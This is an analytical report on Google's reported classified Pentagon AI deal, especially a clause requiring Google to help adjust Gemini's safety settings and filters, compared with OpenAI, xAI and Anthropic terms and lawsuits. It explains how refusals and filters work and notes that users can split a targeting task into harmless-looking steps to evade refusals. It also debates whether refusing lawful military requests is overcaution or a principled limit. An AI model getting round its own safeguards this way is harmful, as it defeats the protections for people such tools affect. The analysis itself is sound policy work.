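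Tillipman observes that termination means withdrawing the technology entirely, and that by then the government has already done what the company objected to. Even if Google has the right to terminate, it would have to take Gemini away from people doing translation and logistics to stop one intelligence unit. If government staff ran an isolated installation, Google would also depend on them to delete the model.

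The government might not let Google withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready. According to Fox News' sources, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel access to Claude. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It is debatable whether the law covers an AI company that refuses to serve a customer, but few companies would want to test that in court.

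Google could more simply let the contract run out, which could happen in July 2027 if the agreement follows the July 2025 contract. Google might use the deadline to ask for a right to see logs or a binding ban on some uses. The Pentagon has prepared for such pressure by signing up several suppliers. Stanley, its AI chief, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", as eWeek reported. Google would have more leverage if military staff had built many of their tools around Gemini, since replacing it would then take time.

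### Staff and publicity

Google's employees have pushed it out of a Pentagon contract before. In 2018 around 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. The Pentagon still got the technology because Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

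Staff seem to have less influence now. By May, the 2026 letter had about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later made it harder to organize by shutting down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. The former employee also said that layoffs across the industry have weakened workers' position. Google responded to the 2026 protest with a memo saying that it "proudly" works with the military. Some researchers have resigned since, but there is no sign that Google has tried to reopen the agreement.

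Publicity can work faster. OpenAI quickly changed its surveillance terms after public criticism, but its critics were attacking terms it had published. Google would find it much harder to object publicly to a particular secret use. It might not know about the use or might be forbidden to describe it, and by objecting it would admit that Gemini had been involved and criticize a customer that has shown it will retaliate. Journalists and whistleblowers are more likely to start a public argument about such a use.

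### What Google can refuse before it signs

Google had much more control in February 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. The contest asked companies to turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February that it would not continue, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

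It is not entirely clear why Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review, according to the longer version of the report in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The ethics review probably mattered, since Google's explanation is the kind a company gives when it wants to leave quietly, but the published details don't prove that the review caused the withdrawal.

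Either way, Google could leave without showing that the project was illegal or persuading a judge. It also knew what use it was refusing, because the contest's organizers had described it. But when Google provides general access to Gemini on a classified network, it agrees before the Pentagon chooses the uses.

Google can still refuse to provide some models and services. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was giving the Pentagon access to its models but not developing custom ones for it. If that describes the agreement accurately, Google could refuse to train a version of Gemini for choosing targets, or to send engineers to connect Gemini to a weapon. It might also keep a new model off classified networks, unless it has promised to supply new models as they come out.

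The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* doubts that the line between selling access and building weapons means much on a classified network. The line does matter for difficult engineering, because a chatbot can't fly a drone swarm without a lot of additional software and testing. It matters much less for simple tasks such as turning the spoken word "left" into a digital instruction. A general-purpose model can do that easily, so the Pentagon's own programmers could probably build that part with Gemini's API. The Pentagon also picked OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, among others, for the contest, so Google's withdrawal mainly deprived it of Google's engineers.

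## What does the duty to adjust safety settings and filters involve?

The safety-settings clause reportedly requires Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. This duty probably goes beyond the controls that ordinary customers can change, because the Pentagon wouldn't need much help with those. It is far less certain that Google has to retrain Gemini to refuse less, since that depends on contract language that nobody has quoted.

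### Where a model's limits come from

If a military analyst gives an AI model 500 witness statements about a massacre and asks for a summary of who did what, the model itself might refuse. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further on examples of good behavior, which include refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the billions of numbers that make up the model, so it remains when the model is copied to an isolated military server. No setting turns this tendency off, so a developer usually has to train the model again to change it reliably. This can have side effects. For example, a model that has learned to discuss killing in war more freely may also discuss other killing more freely.

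The organization that deploys the model, known as the operator, can also set limits by writing instructions that the model receives with each request. A bank might tell the model to discuss only banking, while the Pentagon might tell it that its users are authorized analysts who need frank descriptions of violence. An operator can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but they work only as far as the model's training leads it to follow them. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests regardless of the operator's instructions.

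Filters are separate programs that check the analyst's request before the model answers it, or the answer before the analyst sees it. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for business customers, describes them as a barrier that doesn't "directly influence the model's behavior". In a code sample from the guide, the operator tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Gemini starts to comply, but a filter on its strictest setting rates the answer as moderately likely to be harassment and withholds it.

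Google could remove a filter from a military server without changing the model. But if the model refused an analyst's request for a summary because of its training, removing the filter would not change that.

### What any Gemini customer can already change

Google says it gives the Pentagon its commercial models, so Google's public documentation is the best available guide to the controls the Pentagon started with, though the classified version could differ.

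Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for software developers, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get around the safeguards. The customer picks a threshold for each category. "Block few" stops only content with a high probability of being unsafe, "block some" also stops medium-probability content, and "block most" stops low-probability content as well. The customer can also choose "off", the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google explains this default by the model's "inherent safety", which suggests that the company relies mainly on training to prevent harmful answers.

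Google's guides cover different versions of the service and don't all list the same fixed protections. *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, has the longest list. The table combines the guides.

| Control | What it covers | Can an ordinary customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, plus jailbreak prompts in the developers' guide | Yes, one category at a time |
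| Filter for prohibited content | Mainly child sexual abuse material | No |
| Filter for sensitive personal information | Answers that risk exposing data such as financial account numbers or national IDs | No |
| Built-in protections against severe harms | Child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, among others | No |
| Refusals that come from training | Whatever Google trained the model to decline | Not through a setting, though the operator's instructions may have some effect |

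Google doesn't explain how the built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons work. They could be filters, effects of training or both. The difference matters a lot for the Pentagon, because Google could probably switch off a filter for one customer quickly.

None of the adjustable filters covers surveillance or targeting. They sort text by its content, not by how someone plans to use it. An officer's question about which phones were near three different protests contains no insults, sexual material or instructions for making a weapon. A request to rank 900 buildings by how likely they are to hold missile launchers might not trigger a filter either. The fixed filter on personal information could block an answer full of national ID numbers, but a list of names and movements might get through.

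Ordinary customers must comply with Google's Prohibited Use Policy even if they loosen the filters. The lawful-purpose clause appears to free the Pentagon from that kind of restriction, so a technical safeguard may be the only thing preventing it from using Gemini in lawful ways that Google would forbid to others.

### How far does the clause reach?

Outsiders know this clause, unlike the other three, only from The Information's paraphrase, which other news outlets reword. Reuters says Google must help adjust its settings and filters, while Tom's Hardware uses "help modify". Axios omits "help" and says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

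These differences would matter if the words came from the contract, but the reporters were paraphrasing and had no reason to choose their verbs as carefully as a lawyer would. In a contract, a company that must "help" could argue that it only has to give advice and technical support, while one that must "adjust" would have to make the change.

On a narrow reading, Google only has to help the Pentagon set controls that already exist. The phrase "safety settings" fits this reading because Google uses it as a product term for the configuration in which a customer chooses harm categories and thresholds. Google calls the programs that apply this configuration safety filters. If the contract uses the terms in the same way, a Google engineer might fulfill the duty by showing Pentagon staff which threshold to choose. The narrow reading also fits Google's statements that the deal provides API access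 to commercial models and that it isn't building custom models for the Pentagon.

On the narrow reading, the clause would add little to the agreement. The adjustable filters are off by default, and any customer's programmer can change them with a few lines of code. Lawyers don't usually negotiate a special duty to help with something the customer can do alone. But Google says not every business customer can use "block none", a setting that stops the automatic blocking but still reports how harmful each answer seems. Pentagon staff might also need help with even simple changes if Gemini runs on an isolated installation.

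On a wide reading, Google has to retrain Gemini, or supply a variant that refuses less, if meeting the government's request requires it. This reading would make sense if the Pentagon's main problem is refusals and training causes most of them, because a duty to adjust only the filters would leave Gemini still refusing analysts' requests.

Google's earlier contract, from July 2025, gives the wide reading a little support. Like the other three companies' contracts, it anticipated "iterative refinement" of the models for military problems, according to The Intercept, so Google expected its models to change in response to the Pentagon's needs. But refinement could simply mean making a model better at reading satellite images. Anthropic later fought the Pentagon over limits on use, even though its contract has the same phrase.

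*Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces a message to colleagues, sent before the April signing, in which a researcher repeated press reporting that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. "Model-level" sounds like more than a filter threshold, but the phrase is vague and could mean a retrained model or just a different set of instructions.

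A reading between these two seems most likely. Google would have to lift or loosen protections that ordinary customers can't change, at least where it can do so without retraining the model. This reading gives the clause a purpose and is consistent with Google's claim that it isn't developing custom models. For example, Google could turn off the personal information filter for a unit that works with seized bank records. According to the guides, customers can't disable this filter, but nothing in the guides suggests that Google couldn't.

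The published accounts don't mention any limits on the government's requests, such as a right for Google to decline, a requirement that the Pentagon give reasons, or a test that the adjusted model must pass before anyone uses it. They also don't identify who may make a request. A request presumably has to serve a lawful purpose, since the agreement permits no other kind of use, and the text may well contain more limits. In a July letter, Warren requested the full contracts and asked how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of targeting information from AI, but did not ask specifically about changes to filters or refusals.

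### Bullock's argument

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, sees the clause as a serious concession. Bullock wrote in an X post, quoted by Transformer, that the contract appears to make Google remove "any technical safeguards" that stop the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

The argument combines the safety-settings clause with the lawful-purpose clause. If a safeguard blocks a lawful use, the Pentagon can ask Google to change it, and Google has no reported grounds to refuse. For example, if government lawyers approved a program to profile Americans from purchased data and Gemini's safeguards blocked the profiling, Google might have to help change those safeguards to allow it.

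This would be a bigger loss on a classified network than elsewhere, because a model can refuse a request even when nobody from Google can see it. Bullock contrasts Google with OpenAI, which claimed that its technical safeguards would keep its models within its red lines. Axios notes that OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over those safeguards.

Bullock is probably right about the general effect of the two clauses, but "any technical safeguards" goes further than the reported facts. That claim is true only if the duty covers every kind of safeguard, including training, and if "help adjust" can mean removing one. Bullock's qualifier "appears" is therefore important. The surveillance and weapons sentence might also help Google resist a request to enable one of the two uses it names without human oversight, but not a request on any other subject.

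The safeguards may also be worth less than Bullock's argument implies. An officer who wants a target list can break the task into harmless-looking steps, such as having Gemini translate intercepted calls, match phone numbers to addresses, and then sort the addresses by how often certain people visited. A model that would refuse to choose whom to kill might still complete every step. Refusals work best against requests that are obviously dangerous in themselves, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, and a military that obeys the law has little reason to make those.

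### Why the military might need looser filters

Google designed its safeguards for use by anyone. A public chatbot can't distinguish an army intelligence officer from a drug cartel's accountant, so it makes sense to refuse some requests from both. On a classified network, every user has a security clearance and an employer who can punish misuse, and some requests that would be alarming from a stranger are part of these users' jobs.

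A filter for dangerous content could withhold the analyst's summary of the 500 witness statements even though there is nothing wrong with it. Google says that medical or historical discussions that mention violence, for example, may have a low probability of being harmful but a high severity score. Once a customer switches on a filter, the business version of Gemini uses both scores by default, and according to Google, even the most lenient blocking threshold then stops content if either score is high. The version in the developers' guide uses probability alone, so at the same threshold it would probably let the summary through.

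The Pentagon can already solve this problem by leaving the adjustable filters off. Its case for the safety-settings clause is stronger where the protections are fixed. A team that defends military networks may need working attack code to test them, and the built-in protection against cyberattacks could block it. Bomb disposal officers need to know how a device works. A unit that traces terrorist financing has to read account numbers, which the personal information filter is meant to hide.

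Targeting is a harder case. The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT for help prioritizing drone strikes, and it replied that it couldn't provide a scheme for strikes "against specific enemy combatants". That answer is sensible for the public, but commanders in a lawful war have to decide which enemy positions to attack first, and a tool that refuses to discuss the question can't help them. The Intercept, which is very critical of these contracts, accepts that a model would need much looser safeguards to be useful to any military for spying, targeting and killing.

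These are good reasons for Google to adjust some safeguards, but they don't justify a duty to adjust whichever ones the government names. A clearance shows that a user can be trusted with secrets, not that a particular request is lawful or wise. Google could also loosen a protection only for the people who need it, so that the bomb disposal officers could ask about explosives while a personnel office kept the normal limits. It is not known whether changes under the agreement would apply to single units or to the whole department.

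### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A contract document about OpenAI is the best evidence so far of what the Pentagon wanted from AI companies on refusals. The Intercept received it through its lawsuit for the Pentagon's AI contracts. The document, labeled "P00003", is an expanded version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype contract. Its deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines the models as ones built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

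The document doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but a refusal rate depends on the requests in the test. Suppose testers send a model 990 requests for routine intelligence work and ten for help making a nerve agent. A model that refuses only those ten has a refusal rate of 1%, which many people would call minimal, while keeping its most important safeguard.

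OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their final agreement. But The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, P00003, that day. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version.

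Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but couldn't say why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Some days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

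OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft from the Pentagon and said, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI's account could be true even though both sides signed something called P00003 on 6 February, because a draft and a final version can have the same label. The lawyer may have confirmed the wrong file. But the denials concern only one phrase, and a contract could require much the same thing in other words. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, still has the heading about refining "Mission Models". The government redacted all the text under it, so outsiders can't check what replaced the disputed definition, if anything did.

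The document shows what the Pentagon wanted in early 2026, whether it is final or a draft. If it is final, the Pentagon got OpenAI to agree to minimal refusals. If it is a draft, the Pentagon proposed them, by OpenAI's own account. The Pentagon therefore wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests, as well as permission to use it for any lawful purpose. It had in mind models designed for national security, which is closer to the wide reading of Google's clause than to a change of filter thresholds.

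This makes it more plausible that the Pentagon asked Google for something similar, but it doesn't show what Google signed. The document concerns another company, and the government has not released Google's classified amendment. If OpenAI did get the phrase removed, Google might have done the same in April. The Pentagon might equally have learned from OpenAI's objection and offered Google milder wording, such as a duty to help adjust settings on request. The reported paraphrase would fit that history and an ordinary technical support clause equally well.

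## How do the terms compare with those of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic?

Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's published terms on surveillance of Americans, and apparently also on who controls the model's safeguards. Neither company's terms require much of the Pentagon on autonomous weapons. The practical difference is probably smaller than the difference in wording, because OpenAI also lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on firmer limits than Google's or OpenAI's and lost its Pentagon contracts. Outsiders know almost nothing about xAI's terms.

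### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, 27 February 2026, according to Zvi. The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post from the next day, includes two paragraphs of the contract. They provide that:

- The Pentagon may use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", in line with the law, its operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".
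- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also won't take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.
- AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before deployment, as Directive 3000.09 requires.
- Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and certain Pentagon directives.
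- The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
- The system must stay out of domestic law enforcement, except where the law allows it. The contract names the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that keeps the military out of most civilian policing.

Nearly all of these limits refer to rules that already bind the Pentagon, so they add little to the requirement that uses be lawful. The limit on weapons may add nothing. It applies only where some rule requires "human control", but Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that judgment is different from control and that the limit therefore never applies under current policy.

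OpenAI is probably wrong to claim that naming these laws and policies locks in their current versions. Howard and Versweyveld reached the same conclusion, and Zvi reports that almost all legal opinions agree. Zvi thinks the claim has some merit for Directive 3000.09, because the contract cites it by date, but doubts that the directive is much of a barrier.

OpenAI describes other protections besides the contract wording. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", meaning the filters and other safeguards it runs with its models. It also says that its models will run only in the cloud, that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be involved, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. None of these promises appears in the contract language OpenAI published. Some may be in the "System Oversight" section, which the government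 redacted before releasing the contract to The Intercept.

"Cloud-only" means that the models run in data centers and not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. According to Zvi, Anthropic thinks the restriction makes no difference because the model would be in the cloud in any case. For example, a drone could send its camera images to a data center and receive instructions by radio. That would fail if the enemy jammed the signal, so the restriction excludes weapons that must keep fighting without a connection, but it doesn't stop a model in a data center from choosing targets.

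### The surveillance language added in March

OpenAI's critics quickly found a gap in the surveillance terms. The contract limited the handling of "private information", a term that did not cover location records, browsing data and financial details that the Pentagon could buy from data brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

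On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

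OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI didn't publish the wording of that commitment. When Axios reported on the additions, the parties had not yet formally signed them. In its post, OpenAI treats them as part of the agreement, but no signed version seems to be public.

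Zvi quotes Carson, the former Army general counsel, who thought the new language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith but listed ways an "evil" Pentagon general counsel could get around it. Besides borrowing FISA's narrow definition of surveillance, the lawyer could argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single search for everyone who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March would be neither. The lawyer could also argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition.

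The FISA argument seems weak here. If "surveillance" covered only the interception of communications, the contract's mention of commercially acquired information would be pointless, and courts try to give every phrase some effect. The argument about one-off searches is better. It could apply to the Samsung search, but hardly to buying a year of records on a whole city and writing a profile of every resident.

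The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may be a bigger problem. The Pentagon could argue that it limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could answer that the second sentence was meant to go further, because it restricts buying such data, which the Pentagon regards as legal. OpenAI probably has the better argument, but the Pentagon's is plausible enough for its lawyers to rely on until a court rejects it.

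### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic did classified work before any of these deals. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The best account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts.

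Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses that its public policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both were in force.

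The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael in emails that the company didn't think Claude was safe for either use. Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

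### Why the talks failed

Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts from December 2025 until early March 2026. The Pentagon's public demand for "all lawful uses" was stricter than its position in private. According to Zvi, the Pentagon became willing to remove most instances of "as appropriate", a phrase Anthropic's lawyers had objected to in the Pentagon's offer on human oversight. Anthropic in turn offered to allow use of Claude for surveillance under FISA, but not for analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, which the Pentagon insisted on.

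Zvi thinks Anthropic and the Pentagon had probably found acceptable language on weapons, which would make bulk data the main obstacle. His account relies partly on private sources and clearly favors Anthropic, so it warrants some caution, but it fits the rest of the record. Some of what Anthropic considered mass surveillance was legal in the Pentagon's view, so permission for all lawful uses would have allowed it.

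In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. He presented this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's worry is understandable, since nobody would want to wait for a company's answer during a missile attack. But the call would have been a way to get an exception to a ban, and Anthropic could have kept the ban without allowing exceptions.

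Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

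The next day, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Two months later, Google reportedly accepted a clause denying it any right to "veto" the government's "operational decision-making". The similar wording suggests the Pentagon asked for the no-veto clause because of its fight with Anthropic, although nobody has confirmed this.

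People disagree about whether OpenAI took the same deal that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a description of OpenAI's deal as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". Zvi writes that the February version contained much or all of the specific language that Anthropic had turned down. The March additions fit that account less well, because they restrict the use of purchased data, and the Pentagon reportedly wouldn't yield to Anthropic on that. It may have yielded to OpenAI because it trusted the company more, because the deal didn't cover its intelligence agencies, or because its lawyers read the new words as narrowly as Carson's imaginary general counsel.

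The Pentagon and Anthropic may also have been closer to agreement than they sounded. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic is the only American company to have received this designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases.

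Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from sensitive purchases. Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. The government had mainly argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this in court. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access,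 alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

Lin canceled that designation and blocked the president's order and the ban on contractors. But the ruling doesn't entitle Anthropic to a contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could lawfully have dropped Anthropic for insisting on its two limits. The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that case was still open in October.

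Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Its order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

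On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. Apparently, the court had not ruled on the request and the parties had not settled by early December.

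Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of purchases covered by the surviving designation, while Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). As of September, it expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

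Google signed 19 days after the D.C. Circuit let a designation stay in force, so it knew what could happen to a company that refused to agree. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could try to use the same reasoning against any supplier whose model refuses lawful military requests. That would make it riskier for OpenAI to use the discretion it claims over its safeguards, and for Google to resist a request to adjust its own.

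### xAI and the other companies

xAI has reportedly accepted terms similar to Google's on lawful use, but no wording from its classified deal has come out. Nobody outside knows whether the deal mentions surveillance or autonomous weapons, or whether xAI has to change its safeguards on request.

Michael described all eight deals in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement in terms of lawful use, but the deals could differ in almost everything else because the companies sell different things. Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. A duty to adjust a model's filters would mean little to a company that only hosts other companies' models.

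OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms it got, but doesn't say that the Pentagon agreed. If it did, Google could have been offered a "shall not" clause on surveillance in April and either turned it down or accepted it in an unreported part of the agreement.

### The terms side by side

The Anthropic column describes the arrangement that the Pentagon ended, including the two limits Anthropic refused to give up.

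| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes | Uses allowed by its policy for the Pentagon, which included foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Any lawful use, according to press reports |
| Surveillance | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or perhaps only not without human oversight | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Unknown |
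| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used for them, target selection included, without appropriate human oversight and control | Will not independently direct them where existing rules require human control | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Unknown |
| Control of safeguards | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Full discretion, according to OpenAI | Anthropic trained the model but couldn't change it after deployment | Unknown |
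| Place of deployment | Classified networks, including on Google infrastructure; other sites unknown | Classified networks, cloud only, according to OpenAI | Classified networks, through partners' platforms | Classified networks; details unknown |
| Company staff involved | Unknown | Cleared engineers and safety researchers, according to OpenAI | Engineers helped with deployment, according to Zvi | Unknown |
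| Public text | Clauses reported in the press; redacted 2025 contract | Extracts chosen by OpenAI; redacted contracts | Redacted 2025 contract; court records describing the two limits | Redacted 2025 contract only |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is wrong about contract wording, because Anthropic's two prohibitions did not depend on what existing law or policy required. OpenAI may be right about technical safeguards. The court record shows that Claude Gov's monitoring program could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. The model's training could still lead it to refuse some requests, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Zvi wrote in March that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor its use, but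 the court record is better evidence.

### Are Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's?

Google's wording on surveillance is clearly weaker than OpenAI's. Google's text says "should not", which probably doesn't create a duty, while OpenAI's says "shall not", which does. OpenAI's text also covers domestic surveillance of any scale, expressly includes purchased data and has no exception for programs with human oversight, whereas Google's covers only "mass" surveillance and may allow it with such oversight. OpenAI says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can't use its services under its agreement, and nobody has reported a similar exclusion for Google.

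The comparison is closer on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's "will not" is more binding, but the limit depends on rules that the Pentagon can mostly rewrite. Google's sentence has its own standard, "appropriate human oversight and control", and mentions target selection. It is more demanding than OpenAI's but probably not binding. The Pentagon could find a way under either text to let a model select targets with light supervision.

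The largest difference may be who controls the safeguards. Google reportedly has to help loosen them on request, while OpenAI says it decides what they are. Bullock emphasized this contrast, which is serious if both descriptions are accurate. But neither is based on published contract language. The description of Google's terms comes from one anonymous source, and OpenAI described its own terms while defending itself against a public backlash. The disputed draft with "minimal refusal rates" shows at least that the Pentagon had wanted OpenAI's models to refuse much less than the company's post suggests.

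The evidence is also selective on both sides. OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish and had an incentive to pick the most reassuring ones, so the rest could contain concessions like Google's safety-settings clause. Google's full text could contain protections that nobody has reported.

The difference in wording would matter most for a program that the Pentagon considers lawful but the contract restricts. One example is the unit that buys records on a city of 400,000 people and uses a model to profile all of them. Under its March terms, OpenAI could call this a breach, refuse to support it and threaten to terminate the contract. Under Google's reported terms, Google could point out that both sides had agreed the system should not be used this way, but the Pentagon could reply that an officer was checking the results.

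The wording may also affect which requests the safeguards can legally refuse. Zvi reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon both believed that if a contract allowed all lawful uses, it would be illegal to design a model's safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, unless the contract restricted those uses. Zvi doesn't vouch for this theory, and OpenAI evidently sees the law differently. If the theory is right, OpenAI's "shall not" gives it a legal basis for filters that block surveillance of Americans, but not for filters that block other lawful uses. Google's "should not" would give it a much weaker basis for either.

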